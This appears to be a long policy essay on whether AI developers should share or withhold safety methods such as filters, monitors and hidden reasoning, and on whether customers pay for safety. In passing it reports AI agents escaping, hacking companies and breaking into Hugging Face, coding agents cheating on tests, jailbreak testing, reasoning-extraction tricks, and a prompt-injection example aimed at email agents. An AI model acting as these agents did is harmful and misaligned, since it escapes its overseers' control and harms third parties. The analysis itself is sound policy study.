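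Anthropic's leaders might have a motive to distrust OpenAI and still be right to distrust it. The same motive can affect any company that considers itself the responsible one, including OpenAI. Zarkesh's argument is better as a reason for Anthropic to check its judgement of its rivals than as evidence about what those rivals would do with a shared method.

Distrust also matters less for some kinds of sharing. Anthropic published its interpretability research without having to trust anyone, because it asked for nothing in return. It would need far more trust to exchange unpublished methods with OpenAI, or to describe its failures to people who might use them to win its customers.

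### Companies that take and do not give

A company that distrusts its competitors will expect them to use what it shares and give nothing back. B could take A's method and put the $30 million it would have spent on research into building more capable models. A might then be less willing to fund the next method. Askell and colleagues themselves list free-riding on the leader's research among the advantages of entering a market late. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic restricted its model Claude Fable 5 on tasks in frontier AI development because of a related fear, that it might help others build powerful systems without comparable safeguards.

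The main reason to share a safety method, however, is to get other companies to use it, including free-riders. If B installs A's biological weapons filter without paying, that is unfair to A, but fewer people can get help making a weapon. Secrecy also would not prevent all free-riding, because B benefits from A's good record if customers judge the industry as a whole.

A company that takes the method but never installs it is a harder case. Sharing cannot force anyone to be careful, but a law can. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company can meet the challenge alone, and he calls for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. If such a law were well enforced, B would gain less by leaving a safeguard out, and sharing would make it cheaper for slower companies to comply.

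Free-riding does the most damage when the method lets B take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose each model B releases has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and A's method cuts this to 1 per cent. If B then feels safe enough to release two models a year instead of one, the yearly risk returns to about 2 per cent, and three releases would raise it to about 3 per cent. B is most likely to take such risks when the method also makes a model more useful, as human feedback did, because B then has a better product to sell. A filter that only blocks help with biological weapons does much less to help B sell its model, though B might still release a more dangerous model because it trusted the filter too much.

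## The case for deciding method by method

People who hold the third view think a company should decide separately whether to share each safety method, and sometimes each part of one, because they expect methods to differ in how much they earn and how much good sharing them does. Company A's fix for cheating agents, for example, earns it $10 million a month, while its filter that blocks help with biological weapons earns little and does the most good if competitors install it too.

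### Two tests

Companies can use two tests to decide whether to share a safety method. A method passes the attacker test if publishing it would not help someone defeat the safeguard, and it passes the capability test if publishing it would not make rivals' models more capable as well as safer. A list of the exact phrases that a filter blocks fails the attacker test, because anyone who reads it knows what to avoid. Training models on human feedback fails the capability test, because it made them more useful. A form for reporting accidents passes both tests.

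Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, apply similar reasoning to governments. They worry that joint work could speed up AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opening for sabotage. They judge verification (checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) easier to share than evaluations. Verification mostly confirms what the system's owner already knows, while evaluations of weapons-related abilities can contain secrets about weapons. They also consider shared protocols fairly safe, because these mostly record common knowledge.

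Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation but left its benefits for later work. Their ranking therefore shows what is least risky to share, which may not be the most useful. For example, a protocol that gives a rival no new knowledge may also do little to make the rival's models safer.

For the methods that AI companies use, the two tests give roughly these answers:

| Kind of method | Would publication help attackers? | Would it make rivals' models more capable? | Commercial value | What the tests favour |
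|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Usually little | Often | High if customers notice the result | No clear answer |
| Evaluations | Yes, if the questions contain dangerous knowledge | A little, by revealing abilities worth developing | Low | Publish procedures, restrict dangerous questions |
| Interpretability tools | Usually little | Possibly, by showing how to improve a model | Moderate, higher where customers need explanations | Publish most of them |
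| Filters | The design a little, the exact rules and weights much more | Hardly | Low as a selling point, higher if they cut costs | Publish the design, keep the rules |
| Monitors for AI agents | Yes, if they show what the monitor misses | Hardly | Moderate | Publish the design, keep the details |
| Incident data | Yes, until the company repairs the weakness | A little | Low, and often embarrassing | Warn other developers first, publish after the repair |

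Methods tend to be commercially valuable when, under the capability test, a company should be cautious about sharing them, because a training method that makes a model more useful both attracts customers and strengthens any rival that learns it. A company that applies the test in good faith will therefore often keep secret the same methods it would have kept secret for profit.

The ratings also depend heavily on who makes them. In an early 2024 draft report on collaboration between AI laboratories, the author looked at cooperation in aviation, energy, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity, then rated nine safety practices by subjective judgement. The text treats risk assessments, attack testing, outside audits, incident reporting, division of duties and background checks as safe to share widely, and recommends more care with evaluations, alignment techniques and cybersecurity. But the report's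 table contradicts the text on two of the nine practices. It rates incident reporting as high-risk, because a report might alert rivals to a new ability, and information security as low-risk. Much of the risk depends on what a practice includes. For example, a company can harmlessly publish advice to encrypt a model's weights, but not a plan of the servers that hold them.

### A published filter with private rules

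In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic published the design of its main filter against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People write rules about what the model may and may not discuss, an AI system generates examples from those rules, and the company trains the filter on them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

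Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor with two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes its answer. It costs almost nothing to run because the model has already done most of the computation. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second filter, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the question and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

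final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

In a month's trial on real traffic, the new system refused 0.05 per cent of requests, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. For a company that spends $100 million a year running its models, the new system would cut the cost of filtering from about $24 million to about $1 million. Savings like these can make a filter commercially valuable even if few customers would pay for it, but Anthropic still published this one.

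A competitor can learn a lot from the paper, which gives the training formula, several of its settings and the weights in the final score. The main text omits the wording of the rules, the training examples and the score at which the probe passes an exchange on. Cryptographers similarly publish a cipher and keep only the key secret. But a filter's rules are harder to change than a key, because they reflect lasting facts about which knowledge is dangerous.

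Publishing the trained probe would help competitors little. Company B could use the idea, but it would have to train its own probe, because the published one reads the internal activity of one particular model. Publishing the second filter would help B more, because B could run it in front of any model, but an attacker could also use it for practice.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the new system. They found one serious weakness, but no trick that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Against the 2025 type of filter, testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none if the attempts were independent. The result is encouraging, but one test of this size can't show that the new filter is harder to break. The test also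 didn't measure the effect of publication, which would require comparing attackers who had read the design with attackers who had not.

### A safeguard that anyone can download

OpenAI divided its method differently. In October 2025 it released two safeguard models whose weights anyone can download, use and modify (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The user gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A games forum might use it to find posts about cheating. The user can change the policy by editing the document, whereas a traditional filter would need retraining.

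The released models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses in its own products. In OpenAI's tests, they performed about as well as the internal tool. They scored slightly higher on one set of moderation examples, though the difference was not statistically significant, and marginally lower on another.

The release looks bad on the attacker test because attackers can practise on the downloaded models. But they do not have OpenAI's internal policies or the smaller filters it runs alongside Safety Reasoner, so a trick that works on the downloaded models may fail against the full system. The release does well on the capability test because the models are versions of gpt-oss, which was already open, and OpenAI trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data. The company concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss still applied.

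OpenAI probably gave up little commercially. The model is slow and expensive to run on everything, and in some recent launches OpenAI devoted up to 16 per cent of total computing power to safety reasoning. A filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. Large competitors can afford to collect such examples, so the main beneficiaries are likely to be smaller companies and online platforms, such as Discord, which helped test the model. The release is therefore good evidence that a company can share a safeguard without obvious harm, but weaker evidence that sharing it will help the company's closest rivals.

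### Reasoning that users cannot read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can be useful for safety, because a monitor that reads it may detect a model planning to deceive its user. Competitors can also use it to train their own models.

When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it decided not to show users the raw text of its reasoning. Its explanation, quoted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), listed several factors, including "user experience, competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the text. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so the company must not train the reasoning to follow its content policies. It did not want users to see reasoning that had not been trained this way.

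A company can leave a model's reasoning untrained and still show it, so the need for monitoring does not by itself justify hiding it. Untrained reasoning may also contain harmful material, which is a real reason to hide it, at least on dangerous subjects, but a weaker reason to hide how the model solved a crossword. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on the reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because developers who build on a model need to see how it reached its answer.

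By late 2026 the three largest American developers all kept the raw text from users:

- OpenAI charges developers for the reasoning that its models write but does not return the text.
- Anthropic never returns the raw text either. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but its newer models leave even that out by default. Anthropic's stated reason for using summaries is "preventing misuse".
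- Google returns only the final answer by default and offers summaries as an option, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Developers had objected when Google earlier replaced raw reasoning with summaries. As VentureBeat reported, a product manager at Google DeepMind responded that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that few people read the text in the Gemini app.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek does return its model's reasoning, as its *Thinking Mode* shows. DeepSeek gives up less by doing this than OpenAI would, because DeepSeek usually releases its models' weights, and anyone who runs such a model can read the reasoning anyway.

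Anthropic has since added a technical barrier. It sends developers the reasoning in encrypted form, and they return it with each new message so that the model can continue its work. Some people had found they could get the model to reveal the text by altering earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that blocks this. The check applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 and, on the newest models, to all accounts. Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent distillation, and warns that systems trained this way can gain abilities without Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

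This is a serious concern under the capability test, because Company B could copy A's skill at chemistry from its model's reasoning and leave out A's filter. But A would also lose commercially, whatever B did about safety. Hiding the reasoning also harms safety, because customers and outside researchers lose a way of checking what the model is doing. A summary only partly replaces it, since readers cannot tell what the summary omits.

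### Separating security from commerce

Companies have occasionally said which motive for secrecy matters most. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company had kept details of its GPT-4 model secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models became more dangerous. More often a company cites both competition and safety, or only the one that sounds better, and outsiders can't tell from its secrecy which mattered more.

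A defender of the third view can reply that the company's motives do not matter. If publishing a filter's rules would help someone build a weapon, the company should keep them secret even if it cares only about sales. This is right for clear cases, but most training methods are unclear cases. There, the company applies the tests itself, knows facts that nobody else can check, and profits from keeping the method secret.

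A company's motive for keeping or sharing a method is easiest to judge when security and commercial interest favor different choices. Keeping a fix for cheating agents secret does little for security, so a company that withholds it is probably protecting its sales. Anthropic published a much cheaper filter despite a commercial reason to keep it secret, which is evidence against that motive.

A company could also offer the method privately to a competitor, as a check on its stated reason for secrecy. Suppose A says it withholds its filter's rules only because attackers might read them. B is not an attacker, so A should be willing to give B the rules under a confidentiality contract, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for such exchanges. If A refuses, it may be protecting its lead, or it may doubt that B can keep a secret. This check does not work for methods that fail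 the capability test, because the danger then comes from the competitor itself.

A time limit on secrecy can help outsiders judge a company's motive if the company ties the limit to its reason for secrecy. Suppose A retires its filter's rules after six months and B needs 12 months to build an equally good filter. If A publishes the old rules at six months, it probably withheld them for security. If it waits until B has caught up, a commercial motive is more likely, unless the new rules repeat so much of the old ones that publication would still help attackers. Outsiders learn much less from a fixed delay for every paper, as in Google DeepMind's publication rules, because the same six months could serve either purpose.

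A more direct check is to let an outside reviewer examine the secret under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could give one group of testers only the published design and a second group the withheld details as well. If the first group took an average of 100 hours to find a serious weakness and the second took 95, secrecy would add almost nothing to security. If the second group took 10, the company would have a strong case for secrecy. The reviewer could publish these figures without revealing the details. For hidden reasoning, the reviewer could train one small model on the raw text and another on the summaries, then compare their abilities.

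Such a review would show whether a security reason for secrecy is sound, which matters more to the public than whether the company sincerely believes it. It is plausible that reviewers could get the access they need. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's filter, although they report no comparison of this kind. The choice of reviewer would matter, because a consultant who depends on the company for future work has a reason to avoid saying that its secrets are unnecessary.

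## Do customers pay for safer AI?

A company can profit from a secret safety method only if customers will pay for what the method does. A customer might pay more for a coding agent that doesn't cheat on its tests, but nothing extra for a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon. Sales figures rarely show whether customers are paying for safety, because the safer model is often also faster, cleverer or cheaper.

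### What Anthropic told investors

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors that its focus on safety attracts enterprises. It also warns that a safety lapse could damage the business, and that its precautions could slow it down relative to rivals. These statements deserve more weight than remarks in an interview, since investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. But fear of the same lawsuits leads companies to list every risk they can think of, and a general statement that safety attracts enterprises doesn't show how many chose Anthropic for that reason or how much more they paid.

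According to the same filing, models Anthropic had released in the previous six months earned more than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Revenue for the quarter was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so the new models earned more than $13.5 billion.

The figure compares Anthropic's models only with one another, so it doesn't show that customers buy capability and care little about safety. A bank could choose Anthropic because it considers Anthropic careful, and then use the company's newest model, which may also be safer than the last one.

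The figure is better evidence that delay is expensive, because a model earns most of its money within a few months. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion a month for six months, until a successor replaces it. If extra safety testing delays it by two months and the successor arrives on time, the company loses $4 billion in sales, minus whatever customers spend on the older model while they wait. A safety method that doesn't delay a release is therefore worth much more to A than an equally good one that delays it by two months.

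Customers could also change companies. Fried (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. Most of them seem to have stayed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. They may have trusted Claude, liked the code it wrote, or found more uses for AI. Price mattered too. Price cuts and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may have been responsible.

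### What people say they would pay for

A researcher can isolate the value of one feature by varying it separately from the price. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, did this in June 2026 with 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the company trained its model on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how strongly each feature and each extra dollar influenced the choice, and then divided one by the other:

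value of a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of one dollar.

On this measure, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

These choices were between hypothetical plans, and people may be less willing to spend real money. More than 80 per cent of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they wrote. A company that protects its users' data may therefore earn little from doing so until it tells them.

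The survey also suggests that people can trust one assistant more than another but use it less. Among the 592 people who ranked both, 59 per cent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of all users, and Claude for 7 per cent. Of the people who used Claude, 76 per cent put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou could not tell whether using Claude creates trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. If use creates trust, a good safety record may help a company keep customers more than it helps to win new ones.

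*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. Across the whole sample, the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who chose personalised AI bid more than theory predicted. These results are encouraging for a company that sells data security, but the label removed all uncertainty, which few real safety methods can do.

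Neither experiment measured what people would pay to stop a model from helping someone attack a stranger. A company that suspects misuse may need a person to read the conversation, and Zou estimates that a plan with human review would have to be $11.20 a month cheaper to be as attractive as one without it. This is Zou's largest figure, and it suggests that customers would want a discount to accept some measures that protect strangers.

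### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, so users could then choose between it and a company that had kept a restriction despite serious consequences.

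Some customers switched from ChatGPT to Claude, or at least tried to. Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) reported that nearly four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT's app on 28 February as on the day before. American downloads of Claude more than doubled in two days, rising by 37 per cent on 27 February and by another 51 per cent on the 28th. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28 and 25 per cent on those days. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude had become the most downloaded app in the United States, but called the long-term effect on the business unclear.

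The shift was small compared with ChatGPT's size. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience and every new user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 per cent of its own audience.

Even so, this is the best evidence that some customers will reward a company for protecting other people. But users may have acted out of fear of being surveilled themselves or dislike of Trump, or because Claude was in the news all weekend. They were also rewarding a public refusal, which involves no technique that a company could keep secret, so OpenAI could have matched it by refusing the same uses.

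Payments give a better picture of business customers. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks how many American businesses pay each AI developer. Its *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the share paying Anthropic rose from 24.4 per cent in February to 30.6 per cent in March, Anthropic's largest monthly gain. Much of the rise probably had other causes than the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, because the previous record gain was in February and the break came only in the last days of that month.

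In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption, by 34.4 per cent to 32.3. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, named three threats to Anthropic's position in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*: its incentive to sell customers expensive models, recent outages and declining quality, and updates that raised costs. He thought the cost of switching to OpenAI's coding tool was minimal. By August OpenAI was gaining ground again, and Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reported that businesses readily changed models for performance, price or data constraints. Of these, only data constraints have much to do with safety, and they concern the customer's own data. However, payment records do not show why a business chose a model, and one that wants better performance may partly want fewer mistakes.

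The designation also lost Anthropic business. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the damage that executives described in court filings when the company sued the government. One partner switched to a rival model, which eliminated more than $100 million of expected revenue. The dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, a customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with doubts or questions. Its chief financial officer said the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

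The executives had a reason to emphasise the damage, since they were asking a court to stop it. The deals they described add up to about $300 million, and some of the disrupted negotiations may have succeeded later. Anthropic's revenue then grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter, so any loss was small compared with its growth, although revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. The customers also had reasons to avoid Claude that were unrelated to the quality of Anthropic's safeguards. A defence contractor that depends on the Pentagon, for example, might avoid it even if it approved of every restriction.

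### Safeguards that drive customers away

Anthropic's data retention rule is a clearer case of a safeguard that buyers disliked. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began storing all prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. Stored records can help a company find misuse that no single message reveals, such as a cyberattack split into harmless-looking steps. But a law firm may have promised its clients that no supplier would keep their documents.

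Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the data retention requirement as one likely reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Claude models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic said it would drop the requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from enterprises. By 23 November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

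The customers objected to the storage, but not necessarily to monitoring. A month before Anthropic's reversal, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and answers. If such a system catches as much misuse as monitoring that relies on stored records, competition for customers will have produced a better safeguard for everyone.

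This suggests how the commercial motive can apply to a safeguard that mainly protects people other than the customer. Customers notice when a filter refuses a harmless request, slows an answer or stores their data, so a company can win business by reducing these problems. They do not notice whether the filter caught an attack on someone else, so they put little pressure on the company to make it catch more. A less intrusive safeguard is therefore a valuable trade secret, even though sharing it would make rivals that adopted it safer. If a rival leaves its filter off only because customers dislike it, a less intrusive method would persuade the rival to turn it on, but that is the method its owner has most reason to withhold.

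Excessive refusals can drive away customers, including those using a model for defence. A security team and an attacker may both ask a model how a piece of malicious code works, and a filter that checks only the question cannot easily tell them apart. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the guardrails on American models hindered its defence. It turned to a Chinese open-source model, so the American companies lost the work. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) cites a July 2026 Fortune report on the incident.

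Companies also earn money from customers whom stricter enforcement would remove. According to Fried, Anthropic told investors that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Revenue for those months was about $33.2 billion, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Not all of them were dangerous. Some outside experts believe that much of the money came from distillation, which Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop because it threatens the company's own business. It has no such reason to remove a customer who pays well and endangers only other people.

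### Protecting the buyer and protecting everyone else

Some kinds of safety benefit the buyer directly. An agent that reads a company's email may receive a message with hidden instructions to forward the client list to a stranger. Obeying would harm the company, so it should be willing to pay for an agent that resists. The same applies to reliability and privacy. But safeguards against misuse, and much of the work on keeping control of powerful models, mostly protect people who have no part in the sale.

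Suppose A can afford only one of two projects, each costing $10 million. One would save its customers $20 million, and the other would prevent $200 million of harm to outsiders. A can charge its customers for part of their savings but can't charge anyone for preventing the harm, so it has a commercial incentive to choose the less useful project.

Harms to customers and harms to other people sometimes overlap. An agent that stops following its instructions may delete its user's files before it harms anyone else, and a monitor that catches the deletion might catch an attack on another company. A business may also fear a lawsuit if an agent it runs injures someone. The argument that profit pays for safety is strongest for methods that protect both groups. The fix for cheating coding agents may be such a method if it also makes agents more honest in other work.

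But buyers and developers often want different things from the same kind of safeguard. Forrester points out that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of its own guardrails, so an enterprise still needs separate ones for anything it wants to detect or prevent. A retailer might want to stop its assistant from promising refunds, which doesn't concern the public. The retailer will pay for that control, but it may pay a company other than the model's developer, and the money won't fund research on preventing the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

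Harm to outsiders can still cost a developer money through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation, which may spread to its competitors. Anthropic's prospectus treats catastrophe largely as a financial risk of this kind. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document covers investors' risks at length and says little about everyone else's, though informing investors is partly what a prospectus is for. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Other people would then bear part of the cost, which weakens the company's financial reason to prevent it.

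Anthropic also has non-commercial reasons to fund safety work. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. This allows it to fund safety work that no customer would pay for, so outsiders cannot assume that its motive is commercial.

The commercial argument is weakest for models that only a developer's own staff use, because these models have no buyers. At a briefing on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino reported his remarks in October, together with admissions by two developers. OpenAI admitted that it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led its agents to break into Hugging Face.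 Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not applied the monitoring it uses on its public models.

Developers can have a good reason to switch a safeguard off in a test. A developer learns little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if a filter blocks every attempt. This does not explain the missing monitors, since a monitor can watch a test and alert staff without blocking anything. Chan's wider claim also covers models in ordinary internal use. He did not say how many companies or models he meant, and he called missing safeguards only a potential factor in some recent incidents.

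A developer still has some self-interest in protecting its internal models. Anthropic warns investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the models that customers will use later. Incidents can also interrupt a company's work. OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time in three months, after another of its agents escaped. But customers cannot compare safeguards they never see, so a company gains few sales by being more careful than its rivals.

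In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic described, both companies already used safeguards on their public models, so neither needed a competitor's secret to protect its internal models. A competitor's method would help only if it slowed researchers down less than their existing safeguards.

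## How much safety work companies withhold, and why

Companies rarely announce that they are withholding a safety method, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence: counts of published papers and employees' accounts of unpublished work. This evidence leaves little doubt that the leading developers withhold some safety work, but it shows much less clearly how much they withhold or why.

### What publication counts show

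Delaney and colleagues made the most detailed early count, covering 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 31 dealt with human feedback, 19 with interpretability, 10 with robustness (how a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and 9 with evaluations. The other 11 fell into five smaller categories. They found no papers on the safety of AI systems that interact with one another or on the control of models that might be misaligned.

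A gap like this could mean that companies were not doing the research or that they were doing it in secret. To help judge which, Delaney and colleagues considered how much each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. If a company had little to gain, it probably was not doing much of the research in secret. They found few papers and weak incentives in three areas: interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are simple demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour that researchers can use to test remedies.

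Human feedback was the largest category of papers, even though it makes models more useful to customers. This suggests that companies did not simply hide whatever was worth most to them. But they may have done far more research on human feedback than they published, and the count stops in July 2024.

The number of papers a company publishes cannot show what share of its safety work it withholds. Suppose a company finishes 40 safety projects in one year and publishes 20. Two years later it finishes 100 and publishes 30. It now publishes 50 per cent more papers, but the share of its work that it withholds has risen from 50 to 70 per cent.

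Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and added Meta and Microsoft. Of the five companies' 2,157 papers on generative AI, 383, or about 18 per cent, were on safety and reliability, compared with 13 per cent at six leading American universities. The researchers also found signs that companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but also that it had changed from a research laboratory into the home of Gemini, Google's main AI model. That change could reduce publishing even if DeepMind withheld nothing, because people who build products write fewer papers.

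The fall covers generative AI research as a whole, so it is weak evidence about safety methods. DeepMind also started from a very high level, and a company can restrict what its researchers publish and still publish more than its rivals. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers and counted 969 generative AI papers from Google and DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic.

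Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole collection, although developers run filters on products that millions of people use. Much of what companies know about running these filters has evidently not reached the research literature. The count left out the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic issue with new models, and some of this knowledge may be there.

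More recent scores measure openness in general. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in July. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and none of the other six did better than a D+. DeepSeek received a D- even though it usually releases its models' weights. The ten indicators behind these grades include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, reports serious incidents and signs voluntary commitments. None of them measures how much safety research a company publishes, so a company could keep every training method secret and still do well.

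The index assesses technical safety research as one of four indicators in another category, so the published grade doesn't show how companies did on that research alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of large general-purpose models became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before. This is a reason to doubt that the openness Delaney and colleagues recorded has lasted, but the finding also covers more than safety methods.

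### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind barred some papers outright, including ones that contained sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors.

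Most of this concerns research in general, not safety in particular. A "strategic" paper might describe a cheaper way to train a model. But the former researchers also said DeepMind was cautious about papers that made Gemini look less safe than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back safety research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, DeepMind did not want to appear "hostile".

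Unlike A's fix for cheating agents, an unflattering safety comparison would not teach company B how to make its model safer, so it is not the same kind of trade secret. But it would help customers choose the safer product, so hiding it undermines the race to the top, which depends on customers knowing which company is ahead. It is harder to say whether companies should publish research on a rival's weaknesses, because attackers could use it. DeepMind could avoid that problem, and most of the appearance of hostility, by warning OpenAI privately.

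DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed and said it still shared a lot of research. Several sources agreed and the company partly confirmed their account, so it is good evidence that the rules existed. It is weaker evidence about safety methods, because it does not show how often DeepMind delayed or refused papers describing them.

Delaying publication by six months can turn a loss on safety research into a profit. In the earlier example, A's fix earns $10 million a month until B catches up, two months after A publishes. If A waits six months to publish, it earns $80 million, or $50 million after the cost of the research, instead of losing $10 million. But B's customers wait eight months for the fix instead of two. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, as Anthropic's figures suggest, the delay protects most of the extra sales from the method.

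### Motives for leaving work unpublished

*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a company might practice "safety hoarding", or withholding important safety research for commercial reasons. Its author is confident that the leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why.

Several of the suggested motives are competitive. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or may not want rivals to have a method that makes models more useful. It may also be preparing for stricter laws. If a new law requires a safeguard that only one company has, that company can comply at once while its rivals have to build their own. A company might also hold a result back until the public cares more about AI risk, so that the announcement attracts more attention. This last motive is doubtful, as the author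 partly concedes, because another company may publish the same result first.

Another motive for withholding safety work is to avoid embarrassment. Suppose A invents a monitor that catches nearly every dangerous action but doubles the cost of running its agent. If A publishes the method and doesn't use it, critics will ask why. A company may be just as reluctant to describe a problem it can't yet solve. Neither reason has much to do with keeping a technique from B, so A might hide the monitor even if B already had one.

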